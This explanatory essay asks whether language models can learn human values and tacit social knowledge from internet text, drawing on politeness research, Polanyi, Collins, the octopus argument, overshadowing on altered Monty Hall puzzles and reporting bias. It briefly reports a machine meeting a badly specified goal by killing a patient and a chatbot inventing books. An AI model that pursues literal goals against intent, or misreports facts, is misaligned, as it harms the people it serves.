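# Learning human values from internet text: how much a machine can understand about people, and how fast

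## What does it mean to learn human values from text?

Value learning is the proposal that an AI system should infer what people value from data about them, instead of having programmers write those values by hand. The largest source of such data is text, mostly from the internet. Language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, learn to predict that text and are usually then trained to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers disagree about how much a model can understand about people by learning this way, and how quickly, partly because people seldom state much of what they know about each other.

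A guest arrives at a friend's flat after work. When the friend gets up to see what is in the kitchen, the guest says, "Don't go to any trouble." If the host takes this literally and sits down again, the guest may go hungry, but if the host cooks for an hour, the guest will feel like a burden, which she was trying to avoid. Most people would bring out some bread and cheese, say that it needed eating, and see whether she takes any. This requires the host to know things the guest didn't say: that people often refuse food out of courtesy, that someone who had already eaten would probably have said so, and that this friend hates a fuss.

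Such cases belong to pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what people mean by their words in a given setting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the philosopher Paul Grice's account, in which listeners assume that a speaker is trying to communicate sensibly and use that assumption to work out the meaning. A fitting reply also depends on social factors. *PragAlign* (2026), a paper on software that helps people write replies, lists several from politeness research: how close the two people are, which of them has power over the other, how large the imposition is, and what rights and obligations each expects the other to respect.

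Sometimes there is no plain fact about what the speaker wants. *Ostensible invitations* (Isaacs and Clark, 1990) draws on 156 sincere and insincere invitations, collected mostly from students' notes and memories. In one, a man rang his girlfriend to cancel a study date because friends had asked him out, then asked if she wanted to come along. Both understood that he expected her to say no. If she had asked whether he meant it, "yes" would have been a lie, but "no" would also have been untrue, because in other circumstances he would have liked her company. Listeners can recognise such invitations from the situation. Of the insincere invitations that Isaacs and Clark analysed, 75% came only after the other person had overheard the plans or asked about them, compared with 19% of the genuine ones.

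Customs differ too. In *Offering and hospitality in Arabic and English*, Grainger, Kerkam and colleagues (2015) describe a café visit by their own politeness research group. An English member offered to buy coffee, and every Arabic speaker declined because their custom is to refuse the first offer and accept the second. The English members understood this only when the group discussed it later. They then recognised the same convention from British homes, where it applies to offers of a second helping. *Yes or no* (2020) found that Mandarin speakers also made both genuine and ostensible refusals in role-played offers and invitations.

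### Why infer values instead of writing them down

Anyone who tried to program a household robot for this guest would soon run into exceptions. The rule "offer again after one refusal" would suit her but annoy someone who is fasting, and a rule about fasting would require another rule for telling who is fasting. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a 2015 report, Soares raised the same worry about far more capable machines, which would do what their programmers wrote even if it did not match what the programmers intended. His first example is a machine told to rid a human body of cancerous cells, which could satisfy a careless wording of that task by killing the patient. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) also starts from the view that human values are too complex to program, and that the best hope may therefore be a machine that learns them.

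The online essay *What is ambitious value learning?* gives two reasons to learn values from data rather than write them down: even small errors in a specification can lead to bad results, and machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis among a vast number of candidates. The essay considers learning an explicit utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how much people care about them) from human behaviour. A machine with the right utility function could do better than people by their own standards, while one that imitated them could at best match them. The forum post *But exactly how complex and fragile* compares specifying values to describing a face from scratch, where someone may forget the nostrils. It guesses that a system that learned from data would still get some things wrong but would come much closer to the real thing.

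LessWrong's *Value Learning* traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey, who in 2011 suggested a machine that considers many possible sets of values and weights each by its likelihood. Suppose a robot gives a 70% chance that a woman is hungry but too polite to say so, and a 30% chance that she wants nothing. A cooked dinner would be excellent if she is hungry but embarrassing if she wants nothing. Bread and cheese would be acceptable either way, so the robot brings that.

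An old objection to learning values from text, raised by a reader of the essay on ambitious value learning, is that "learn it from the data" is also an instruction that somebody has to write. That person must decide what counts as the human in the data and what to do where the human is inconsistent, and can get either decision wrong.

### How a language model is made

Developers train a model on a body of text called a corpus. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives a passage from the corpus and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that does come next, and repeats this across the whole corpus. Nobody labels the passages that contain norms or values. If a refusal of food in the corpus tends to be followed by a second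 offer, a model learns that pattern only because it improves its predictions.

Post-training comes afterwards and uses far less text. Developers train the model again on examples, ratings or rewards that shape how it behaves. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on this year's international review of AI safety, developers increasingly seek improvements at this stage.

In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) study a case close to the guest's. Under taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, a taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time" and the passenger should insist on paying. The researchers took a small Llama 3 model from Meta and trained it further on 532 examples. Training on good answers improved its fit with Persian expectations by 21.8%, and training on pairs of better and worse answers improved it by 42.3%.

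### Four achievements that people run together

Someone who says that a model understands people may mean that it predicts what people say, predicts what they judge or do, knows what they value, or acts on that knowledge. A system can do one of these without being able to do the next.

Predicting what people say requires the least understanding. A model can answer a guest's "Don't go to any trouble" with "Oh, it's no trouble at all" because the second phrase so often follows the first, even if it has no idea whether the guest is hungry. The taarof study shows that a model can sound polite and still misjudge what a situation calls for. An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of the Llama 3 model's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of its replies met Persian expectations in scenes that called for taarof.

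Some questions about human values are about what people do and judge, such as whether the guest will eat the cheese, or whether others would call a host rude for serving nothing. Current models answer some of these very well. In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) gave eight models short scenes in English and Mandarin and asked them to choose the intended meaning from a list. On indirect requests and hints, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash chose correctly in 96.7% of the English items and all of the Mandarin ones, while the eight models averaged 86.7% in English and 80.8% in Mandarin. Every model did worse on humour, irony and implied meaning when the scenes came from television comedies than when they were written for the test, and the models' mistakes leaned further towards the literal reading than people's did. Even on the comedy scenes, Gemini beat the average of ten native speakers in five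 of six comparisons. However, choosing the right meaning from a list is easier than thinking of the bread and cheese.

Suppose a model correctly predicts that this guest will protest and then eat. She might do so because she is hungry or because she doesn't want to offend the host. If the host suggests a walk instead, these explanations predict different choices, and only a model that knows what she values can tell which she will make. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests this distinction. The test gave nine models a series of choices by one user, who always preferred an option that combined a value with a trivial feature, such as avoiding harm together with formal language. It then swapped the features, so that the models had to predict whether the user would follow the value or the trivial feature. They chose the value in 30% of cases on average, where guessing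 would give 50%. Telling them to go by the value helped, but left them below chance. The examples fitted both explanations equally well, so the result shows which one models tend to favour, but does not prove that they cannot represent the value. That tendency matters a good deal when a model has to guess from limited evidence.

A model can learn what people expect of each other and still fail to act on it. Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested five models, most of them from 2024, on scenes that called for taarof, the Persian custom of ritual politeness. None got more than 42% right when the prompt was in English, even though it mentioned Iran, while native Persian speakers got 81.8%. When the researchers translated the same scenes into Persian, DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. Translating the scenes didn't change the model, so it must already have had much of the relevant knowledge and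 failed to use it in English.

Evidence from newer models is harder to interpret. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model from the Qwen family on 483 culturally sensitive questions, such as a request for sunscreen advice in a place where clothing customs also matter. The model's answers reflected a relevant norm 52.4% of the time, and 76.8% when a larger model, specially trained for the task, first wrote the norms into the prompt. When the small model instead reasoned through the question by itself before answering, it reached only 57.6%. It may not have known many of the norms, so the improvement with the larger model's help is not clear evidence of unused knowledge.

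These are failures to apply knowledge. People also disagree about whether a model that knows what people value would care about it. The companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against superhuman AI, argues that training on human text makes human concepts prominent in a model without making those concepts guide what it does (*If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*).

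### Reported, revealed and reflective values

"What the guest values" is ambiguous as well. She says she wants no fuss, but she eats two helpings of cheese, which suggests that she wanted supper. If she thought it over, she might say that she really cared about a quiet evening with her friend, and that she wishes she could admit to being hungry. "Human values" can mean the values people report, the values their behaviour suggests, or the values they would hold after reflection.

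Much of the technical work tries to infer values from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes, a machine watches what people do and infers their goals, instead of being given a goal. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that such methods assume people act effectively to get what they want. A guest who eats only out of embarrassment violates this assumption. The paper proposes inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour.

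Ashkinaze and colleagues base their account of reflective values on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what people want and what they want to want. In a comment on the essay on ambitious value learning, one reader said that an observer would infer from his behaviour that he valued esteem, comfort and romance. He rejected that picture and identified with the life goals he had reached by thinking. Someone replied that those goals might have been different if he had met the arguments in another order. If that is right, reflection may not lead a person to one fixed set of values, and a machine trying to learn that set would find several candidates.

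Text mostly contains what people report, along with behaviour as someone chose to describe it. Researchers can still learn a lot from it. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) reviews studies that extract values from written arguments and from dilemmas that people post on Reddit, and repeats the warning that such methods can reproduce the cultural and social biases of the text. A corpus cannot determine which of the values in it a machine should adopt. Petersen treats that as a distinctly ethical question.

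### The hope and the doubt

The optimistic argument is that the internet is a vast record of human life, including quarrels, apologies, advice columns and complaints, and that a model can absorb it in months. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that because current models train on billions of samples of human language, they interpret prompts using common conventions, expectations and values, and decent continuations are far more probable than bizarre or harmful ones.

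The online post *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* prompted a more technical version of the argument. The Kolmogorov complexity of human values, K(V), is the length of the shortest program that produces them, which might be very long. According to this argument, the relevant quantity is K(V | D), the length of the shortest program that produces them *given* a snapshot D of the internet. This should be much smaller, since D already contains most of the information. How small it is depends on what people have written down.

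One reason to doubt that a machine can learn human values from text is that people take decades to learn what others want and mean, and most of what they learn is never written down. Persian speakers pick up taarof, as Gohari Sadr and colleagues put it, through "years of immersion and social feedback rather than formal instruction". People also have brains that resemble each other, an advantage that a language model lacks. *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the site of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, suggests that our ancestors came to predict each other by using their own brains as a template. A 2022 Quanta Magazine column goes further and suggests that a generally intelligent machine could not simply adopt goals from outside, and would have to develop them through a social and cultural upbringing of its own. The doubt stems from an older philosophical question about tacit knowledge,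 which people use but have not stated or cannot state fully.

The Sheffield coffee example supports both sides of the argument. The Arabic speakers had followed their custom without explaining it, and their English colleagues, who were politeness researchers, had not learned it from books. But the misunderstanding made them discuss it, and the custom is now described in a journal article that any developer can add to a corpus. A custom is more likely to be written down if it has confused outsiders.

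## Can knowledge gained by living among people be learned from words alone?

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, began his 1960s book *The Tacit Dimension* by observing that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd of thousands but usually can't say how they do it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, an essay on what later writers made of the idea, points out that the phrase is ambiguous. Polanyi may have meant that nobody can put a whole skill into words at any one time, or that some of it can never be put into words at all. If he meant the first, a large enough corpus might contain, spread across many writers, what no single one of them could tell, but if he meant the second, even an endless corpus would leave something out.

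Polanyi gave a formula for part of one such skill, riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over by an angle α must steer into a curve on that side, with a radius r proportional to v²/α, where v is the cyclist's speed. Nobody rides a bicycle by working this out, but the sociologist Harry Collins, whom the essay quotes, thinks a robot with quick enough reactions might. So people can have a skill that they can't describe but someone else can, and reading the description won't teach a person to ride.

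The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised artificial intelligence research from the 1960s onwards, thought that more descriptions alone could not capture what people learn from experience. In his account, beginners follow rules, while experts see what a situation calls for because they have met so many like it. He thought that what experts notice depends on having a body that gets tired and hungry, and on growing up among people who treat some things as important. Skilled typists slow down if they go back to following the rules they first learned. Writing out those rules would record what the typists needed as beginners, but little of what they know now.

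Dreyfus applied this to manners too. In the introduction to the 1992 edition of his best-known book, he borrowed an example from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Someone who receives a gift should give one in return, but the return gift must be different and come later, or it will insult the giver. How different and how much later depend on the people and the occasion. A programmer could add rules for different people and occasions, but each new rule would need someone to judge when it applied.

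Dreyfus is also remembered for wrongly predicting that no computer would beat a grandmaster at chess. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, partly defends him. Dreyfus was right that grandmasters do not search through long trees of moves, Collins argues, but nobody foresaw how little extra searching a computer would need to win without seeing the board as they do. An argument about how people acquire a skill therefore cannot settle whether a machine could match them in a different way. Dreyfus was also mainly criticizing software with hand-written rules, whereas a language model learns from cases, as his experts do, so only the parts of his argument about the body and upbringing still apply to it.

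### Three reasons why knowledge goes unsaid

Collins, who spent decades studying how scientists pass on what they know, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps people from stating it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he describes one kind, relational tacit knowledge, as tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. In the 1970s he visited British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser, and found that no scientist managed it from written sources alone. Collins and Thorne (2026) describe one obstacle in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. The laser had a capacitor about the size of a car battery, and anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode too long, and the laser failed. People who had spent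 time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept the wire short. Many of them didn't know why this mattered, and the explanation in terms of inductance became common knowledge only later.

Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, and Chicago Reference's summary of Collins's book gives the example of balancing on a bike. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by taking part in that society. In one of Collins's examples, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. In another, a martial artist could win a fight by hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat, but other martial artists would not count that as a right move. Most skills involve all three kinds of tacit knowledge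 at once, which is why people took so long to tell them apart.

Collins holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit but that, "as far as we can foresee", they could not do the same for collective knowledge. He adds that some genius may find a scientific explanation of social life and prove him wrong.

Text can carry relational knowledge once somebody writes it down. The host in the earlier example knows that her friend hates a fuss, and could say so in one sentence. Text can also describe somatic knowledge, but it can't give the reader the ability. A description may be enough for a machine that has to understand cyclists but never has to ride. It can learn from written accounts that beginners wobble at low speed and that falling off in front of other people is embarrassing.

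It is harder to say whether collective knowledge can be learned from words. Collins denies that anyone can write it out as instructions, but a corpus also contains vast numbers of cases in which people used their judgement, such as reviews that complain about bread, arguments about whether a player cheated, and apologies for arriving too early. Children also learn most manners from cases, without ever hearing the rule. Even if nobody can state a piece of knowledge, people might still be able to learn it from examples in words, and Collins's own work on expertise gives a reason to think that they sometimes do.

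### Talking like an insider

Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, describes people who can talk expertly about a practical skill they cannot practise. They learn by spending time talking with people who can. Collins himself spent 45 years among physicists who look for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space from violent events such as colliding black holes, and learned to discuss their work without doing it.

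Collins and his colleagues test such fluency with imitation games. Usually, a judge who belongs to a group questions two hidden people, one a real member and the other a pretender, and tries to tell them apart. Anyone can pass as a person with brown hair by lying, because brown-haired people share no special understanding. But passing as a gravitational-wave physicist means answering like someone who has absorbed what physicists take for granted, and Collins reports that he did this convincingly on two occasions. In a 2006 experiment, he and three colleagues found that colour-blind people could pass as people with normal colour vision, whereas people without perfect pitch did badly at passing as people who had it. The colour-blind players had heard others talk about colour all their lives, while few people grow up hearing much about perfect pitch.

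Collins's account of language weakens the argument that understanding people requires a body. He accepts that a language depends on the bodies of the people who speak it, so a community without eyes would never have developed words for red and green. But an individual can learn the community's language without having such a body, because the other speakers have already put their experience into it. As he puts it, in some senses "language contains practice". If that is right, a language model can learn about hunger and embarrassment without having felt them, provided that the people who wrote its corpus had.

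Collins's time among the physicists still differed greatly from a model's training. He arrived as an adult who already knew how conversations work, he learned mostly from speech, and he could ask when he didn't follow. An imitation game also tests only whether someone can answer as a member would. Passing one would show that a model could predict what members say and how they judge, but not that it knew what they valued.

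### The octopus argument

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller deny that a learner can get meaning from text alone. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as the relation between those forms and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), in which e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate by it. They argue that a system that has received only the expressions cannot work out what speakers intend by them.

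"Climbing towards NLU" describes two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who message each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but by spotting patterns in the messages, it learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for advice. The octopus does not know what a coconut or a rope is, so it can offer only the kind of encouragement it has overheard before. When a bear attacks, the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks and gets no useful answer.

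In one reply, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the computer scientist Felix Hill disputed the definition in 2022, arguing that much of a word's meaning lies in its role among other concepts, and that people understand many words without having met anything the words refer to. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, cites research that found the similarities between colours reflected in a language model's internal representations. The octopus should have had no access to those similarities, although it is possible to know that orange lies between red and yellow without knowing what any of them looks like.

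Other philosophers accept that meaning depends on a connection between words and the world, but deny that each learner has to make that connection personally. Hilary Putnam observed in the 1970s that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen suggested that a model's words might refer in the same way, through the history of the people who used them. This is close to Collins's view that a learner can depend on the bodies of others.

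The octopus also has far less language to learn from than a language model does. It overhears two people, while a corpus includes guides to building catapults and advice on what to do about bears. Bender and Koller answer that more text only adds more form, and that new situations will keep arising. But they allow that a system could learn meaning to the extent that its data also represent what speakers intend. People's ratings of a model's answers, which developers use in post-training, are arguably data of that kind.

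The argument is more convincing about whether the sticks will stop a bear, which depends on the bear, than about whether a guest was rude, which depends largely on how others take what she did. For social norms, much of what lies outside a given sentence is other people's reactions, and many of those are in the corpus because people write about them all the time. The guest's hunger, however, would exist even if nobody ever mentioned it.

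### What a missing childhood might leave out

Collins doesn't think a model can become an insider just by reading. His 2024 paper divides socialisation, the process of growing into a group's way of life, into three stages. Children first learn a spoken language and moral ideas at home. They then learn to read and write at school, and some later train as specialists. A language model begins most of the way through the school stage, and takes in the writings of every group at once.

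Collins speculates that the first stage matters because it teaches a baby that the world is stable and that some descriptions of it are true. The baby learns this from adults who call a rattle a rattle every time. A child whose carers used a different name each day would learn neither language nor truth, which Collins takes to be the first piece of a moral compass. Families also limit what a child encounters, so that the child learns which values belong to the society and which are eccentric. On the internet, people with eccentric views are often the most active, and some grow rich by attracting followers. To show that his argument doesn't depend on consciousness, Collins imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and who learns about the world only from the internet. He thinks this child would not form a stable picture of the world either.

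He sees post-training as a late attempt to make up for this, with developers acting as "surrogate parents". In one of his examples, from OpenAI's report on its model GPT-4, an early version began to answer a question about making a bomb and a later version refused.

Collins's evidence for the missing foundation was a conversation in which ChatGPT credited him with six books. One apparently did not exist, and two were other authors' books with altered titles. A referee objected that a later version no longer made this mistake. Collins replied that a simple check against lists of books could have removed the error without removing the tendency behind it, and that if the developers had found a deeper cure, he would like to know what it was. This reply is reasonable, but it makes his claim hard to test. To make it testable, he would need to name a mistake that a system without a childhood must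 keep making, whatever else its developers do.

Collins's argument also does not distinguish knowing what a society condemns from caring about it. A corpus plausibly contains much evidence about what people condemn, and he concedes that mainstream and eccentric values may differ statistically online, though he sees no guarantee that the statistics match the society. Later tests of models' knowledge of social norms bear directly on that. A missing childhood would better explain why a system did not care about the norms than why it could not report them.

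### The fringe paper and the hungry contestant

Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne look at the early stage of new knowledge, when people talk about it but have written little. Their main example is a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard way of detecting gravitational waves. Collins sent it to a small group of physicists in the field. One of them called it professionally done, but the group recognised it as fringe science and chose not to pursue it.

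Collins compiled eight reasons from the physicists' answers and his own knowledge of the field. The physicists had never heard of the author or the journal, and the author had achieved little. The journal's contributors kept citing each other. The physicists also responded to tacit aspects of the style, and the paper looked like a typical attack on relativity, a kind they had stopped taking seriously. Underlying all these reasons was their training, which had taught them where to direct their attention. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists form such judgements mostly in conversation within small groups, which language models cannot join. A model might reach similar judgements from the statistics of the literature, but Collins and Thorne think physicists would not trust it to, because a filter based on what is already common would also reject every radical new idea. One of the physicists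 mentioned the risk of "missing an unknown Einstein".

The case shows that experts use judgements they seldom state. It is weaker evidence that those judgements cannot be learned from text, because several of the eight reasons can be detected in written records. A search of the literature would reveal an unknown journal, a thin publication record or a circle of authors who cite each other. It would be hard to learn from text how much weight to give each sign, and when to make an exception for someone who has earned respect.

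Their experiment uses the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle set on a game show. A car stands behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another to reveal a goat and offers a swap. The first door hides the car with probability 1/3, so the other closed door hides it with probability 2/3, and the contestant should swap. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass. It still recommended swapping, although the contestant could have seen the car. Later versions of ChatGPT answered correctly.

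Collins and Thorne then wrote a new version in which the few survivors of an apocalypse play the game. In April 2025 they gave it to 20 language models, and every one advised the contestant to swap. They also explained the original puzzle to some people and asked them the new question. The researchers kept ten people's answers, and all ten said a survivor might prefer the goat, for milk or meat. In that case the contestant should keep the first box, since it holds a goat with probability 2/3. One person preferred to swap to the open box, where the goat was visible.

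The contrast is striking, but the comparison was not quite fair. The researchers left out four of the 14 people who replied. Two of them had begun to dispute the original solution, and the other two gave no explanation, one answering only "yes" and the other only "no". A model that recommended swapping without mentioning goats was counted as missing the point, whereas a person who did the same was dropped. The people had also just heard the standard solution, which may have led them to expect a catch. And the survivors in the puzzle had "agreed to play the Monty Hall game", so it is not absurd to assume that the contestant wants the car. Even so, it is hard to believe that all 20 models would ignore the goat for that reason.

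This failure concerns values, because the contestant's best move depends on what a person in her position would want. The internet has plenty of text in which hungry people prefer food to a car without petrol, so the models probably had the relevant fact. They failed to apply it to a question that looked like one they had seen many times, much as other models had failed to use their knowledge of Persian manners when the scene was in English.

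### When a famous text hides the question

Collins and Thorne call this second way of failing "overshadowing". When people have written a great deal about one version of a question, a model may give the usual answer even when a small change to the question makes that answer wrong. They repeat two examples that the writer Nikhil Anand tried on OpenAI's GPT-4o. He described a dead cat going into a box with a radioactive isotope and asked how likely it was to be alive a day later. The model's answer was 50%, as if this were Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive. He also asked how a farmer and a goat could cross a river in a boat with room for both. The model gave a plan with several crossings, which fits the puzzle about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage.

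The term comes from machine-learning research. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial data to control how much more often one fact appeared than a competing one. The error rate R followed R = k·log(P/P₀), where P is the ratio of the two facts' frequencies and k and P₀ are constants. Each doubling of P therefore added about the same amount to the error rate. Errors also rose with model size, so using a larger model does not necessarily fix the problem.

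Other researchers have found the same weakness with well-known puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 logic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered ones. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a question about a pair of "permanently infertile" rabbits. A model that reasoned before answering concluded that the infertility must be temporary and calculated the population growth as in the classic puzzle. A model without that extra reasoning correctly answered that there would be no more rabbits.

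The problem has persisted beyond the models of 2025. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tests models on a disguised Monty Hall problem in which the contestants want one particular sheep, for which a billionaire will pay a fortune. The host, who cannot tell the two sheep apart, picks at random among the unchosen doors that hide a sheep, and reveals the ordinary one. He was certain to reveal that one if the contestants had chosen the valuable sheep, but had only a one-in-two chance of doing so if they had chosen the car, so the odds are two to one in favour of staying. Several models still answered "switch", even though the question stated what the contestants wanted. Across eight models, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, average accuracy was 0.96 on standard probability exercises and 0.59 on counterintuitive ones.

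All this supports Collins and Thorne on overshadowing. The evidence is weaker for their broader explanation, that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people have written more. They do not deny that better designs and training help, but they say a model can suddenly improve on a particular kind of question because people have discussed it online or developers have corrected the answer by hand. On this view, ChatGPT came to handle the question about glass doors because Fraser's article led people to discuss it.

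A result in their own paper counts against this. Collins tried another version with ordinary doors, in which the goats had defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Probably no one had written about that before, and they admit they don't know how ChatGPT managed it. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, found something close to the opposite of what they also claim, that models fail as soon as a question is new. Malek's team took a hard puzzle about chameleons that change colour when they meet, and altered one number so that the answer became obvious. They then retold the same easy problem with football fans who change teams. Every model they tested did better on such retold problems than on the ones that still resembled the famous originals, so the models could often do the reasoning when familiar wording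 didn't interfere.

Two further findings suggest that a model's performance depends on its ability as well as on what people have written. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), scores often fell by more than half when the researchers subtly changed a problem, but models that did well on the originals also tended to do better on the changed versions, with a correlation of about 0.72. Avena and colleagues found that, with one notable exception, models did better on the counterintuitive problems when they reasoned step by step. Such reasoning does not always help, as the infertile rabbits show, but it adds no new text to learn from, so some of the improvement clearly comes from how a model uses what it has learned.

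Collins and Thorne expect models to handle the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two, because people will have read and discussed their paper by then. Success would not show that this discussion was the cause, since better reasoning would have the same result. A better test would be to keep a set of new puzzles private and give them to older and newer models. If the newer models did better, discussion of those puzzles could not be the reason.

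### Tacit knowledge inside a network

A model that has learned what a famous text is about, and not just memorised its usual continuation, should use the same knowledge whenever the subject comes up, however someone words it. The philosopher Martin Davies drew a similar distinction in 1990, when he set out conditions under which a network would have tacit knowledge of a rule. Tacit knowledge in his sense requires more than behaviour that happens to fit the rule, but the rule need not be stored in a form that a programmer could read. Davies thought that neural networks of the kind he was discussing could not meet the conditions, but Céline Budding, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, argues that language models can.

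The first condition, semantic description, is that the system's inputs and outputs must stand for something. Budding considers this satisfied because language models take in and produce words, which conventionally refer to things. A follower of Bender and Koller might object that the words refer to things only for the people who read them. Neither Davies nor Budding says in detail what the condition requires.

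The most important condition for tacit knowledge is causal systematicity, which requires a single internal mechanism to produce related answers. Suppose that a network completes both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to" with "Paris". It might have memorised the two sentences separately, which would not count as tacit knowledge, or one mechanism might produce both answers, which would. Researchers cannot tell which from the network's answers alone, but they can by altering its internal parts. Changing a shared mechanism should affect the network's answers to every sentence about the tower's location, but not its answers about other landmarks.

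Budding's evidence comes from a 2022 study of GPT-J, an early language model, by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They disrupted the network's internal activity until it gave wrong answers, then restored one piece at a time to see which pieces brought the right answer back. This pointed to certain modules in the middle layers. They then edited the numbers in such a module so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change largely carried over to reworded questions, and unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. After an edit that put the tower in Berlin, the model described walking to it past the Brandenburg Gate.

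Davies's remaining condition, syntactic structure, requires inputs with similar meanings to share some property that sends them through the same mechanism. He thought networks would fail this condition because they represent "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", with no part identical in both. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Budding proposes a weaker condition, arguing that this similarity can replace the identical part Davies required. The Eiffel Tower edits support her, since they affected reworded questions even though the representations of those questions differed.

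Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over when the fact was reworded, and others altered unrelated facts. When another team repeated the work, edits in different places worked about as well, so the method may not find where a model stores a fact. She thinks it reasonable to assume that newer models have such mechanisms too, but her argument is based on GPT-J.

Davies's conditions concern how a network produces its answers, which is different from what worried Polanyi and Collins. A network could meet those conditions even for a fact that any guidebook states. Collins would not say that a machine has knowledge at all, because it does not share people's social and intentional life. Budding sets aside whether tacit knowledge in Davies's sense is knowledge in any stronger sense, so she and Collins could both be right.

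Finding a mechanism for a tower's location also doesn't show that there is one for courtesy. The tower is in the same city however the sentence is worded, but "Don't go to any trouble" can be a sincere refusal from one guest and a merely polite one from another. To extend Budding's case to social understanding, researchers would need to find a mechanism that helps a model interpret many polite refusals, such as a guest declining a second helping or a taxi driver waving away the fare. Altering that mechanism should change how the model interprets all of them, but the model should still recognise when a guest declines because they have already eaten.

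## What does the internet leave out about people?

Even a model with such a mechanism would have to learn from its corpus how often guests mean what they say. People rarely write about a guest who refused supper because she had already eaten, since there is nothing to tell. They are more likely to write about one who refused out of politeness, went home hungry and complained to a mutual friend. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for this mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them.

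Writers omit obvious details out of consideration for their readers. Grice held that speakers should give listeners as much information as they need and no more. Someone describing a dinner doesn't mention that a guest breathed or ate her soup with a spoon, because readers will assume it, but would mention that she ate it with her hands. Millions of writers make the same choice, so ordinary events are rare in text and unusual ones are common.

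### What a learner would get from counting

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme counted certain words and phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times and "hugged" 610,040 times. "Was late" appeared 368,922 times, and "was on time" only 23,997.

If a learner estimates how often things happen from how often people mention them, the last two figures would lead it to estimate that people are late about 94% of the time. A robot host using that estimate would start cooking too late for a punctual guest. The number of mentions depends both on how often something happens and on how likely people are to write about it when it does. If people are really late one time in ten (an invented figure), a late arrival must be about 138 times as likely to be mentioned as a punctual one. The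 learner would need that ratio to correct its estimate, but nobody writes it down.

Some of those sentences were probably about the hour ("it was late") rather than a person. But Gordon and Van Durme also used Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims about the world, on a different collection of books, news, blogs and encyclopedia articles. It produced 31,168 claims that a person may be late and 14 that a person may be on time.

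Web text also distorts how common different dangers are. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes per mile travelled, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. Cyc, a large database of common knowledge built partly by hand, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people it included from that time were famous.

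Some of this distortion is useful to a machine meant to learn values. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people write more about what they value, even when it is unsurprising. A report on a forest fire gives the number of people killed and homes destroyed, but seldom the number of chipmunks killed. What people mention may therefore be a better guide to what they care about than to what happens. But it is still an awkward guide, because people write about murders and victories for opposite reasons, and they hardly ever write about things they value but can take for granted, such as being able to breathe.

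### Learning from fixed text

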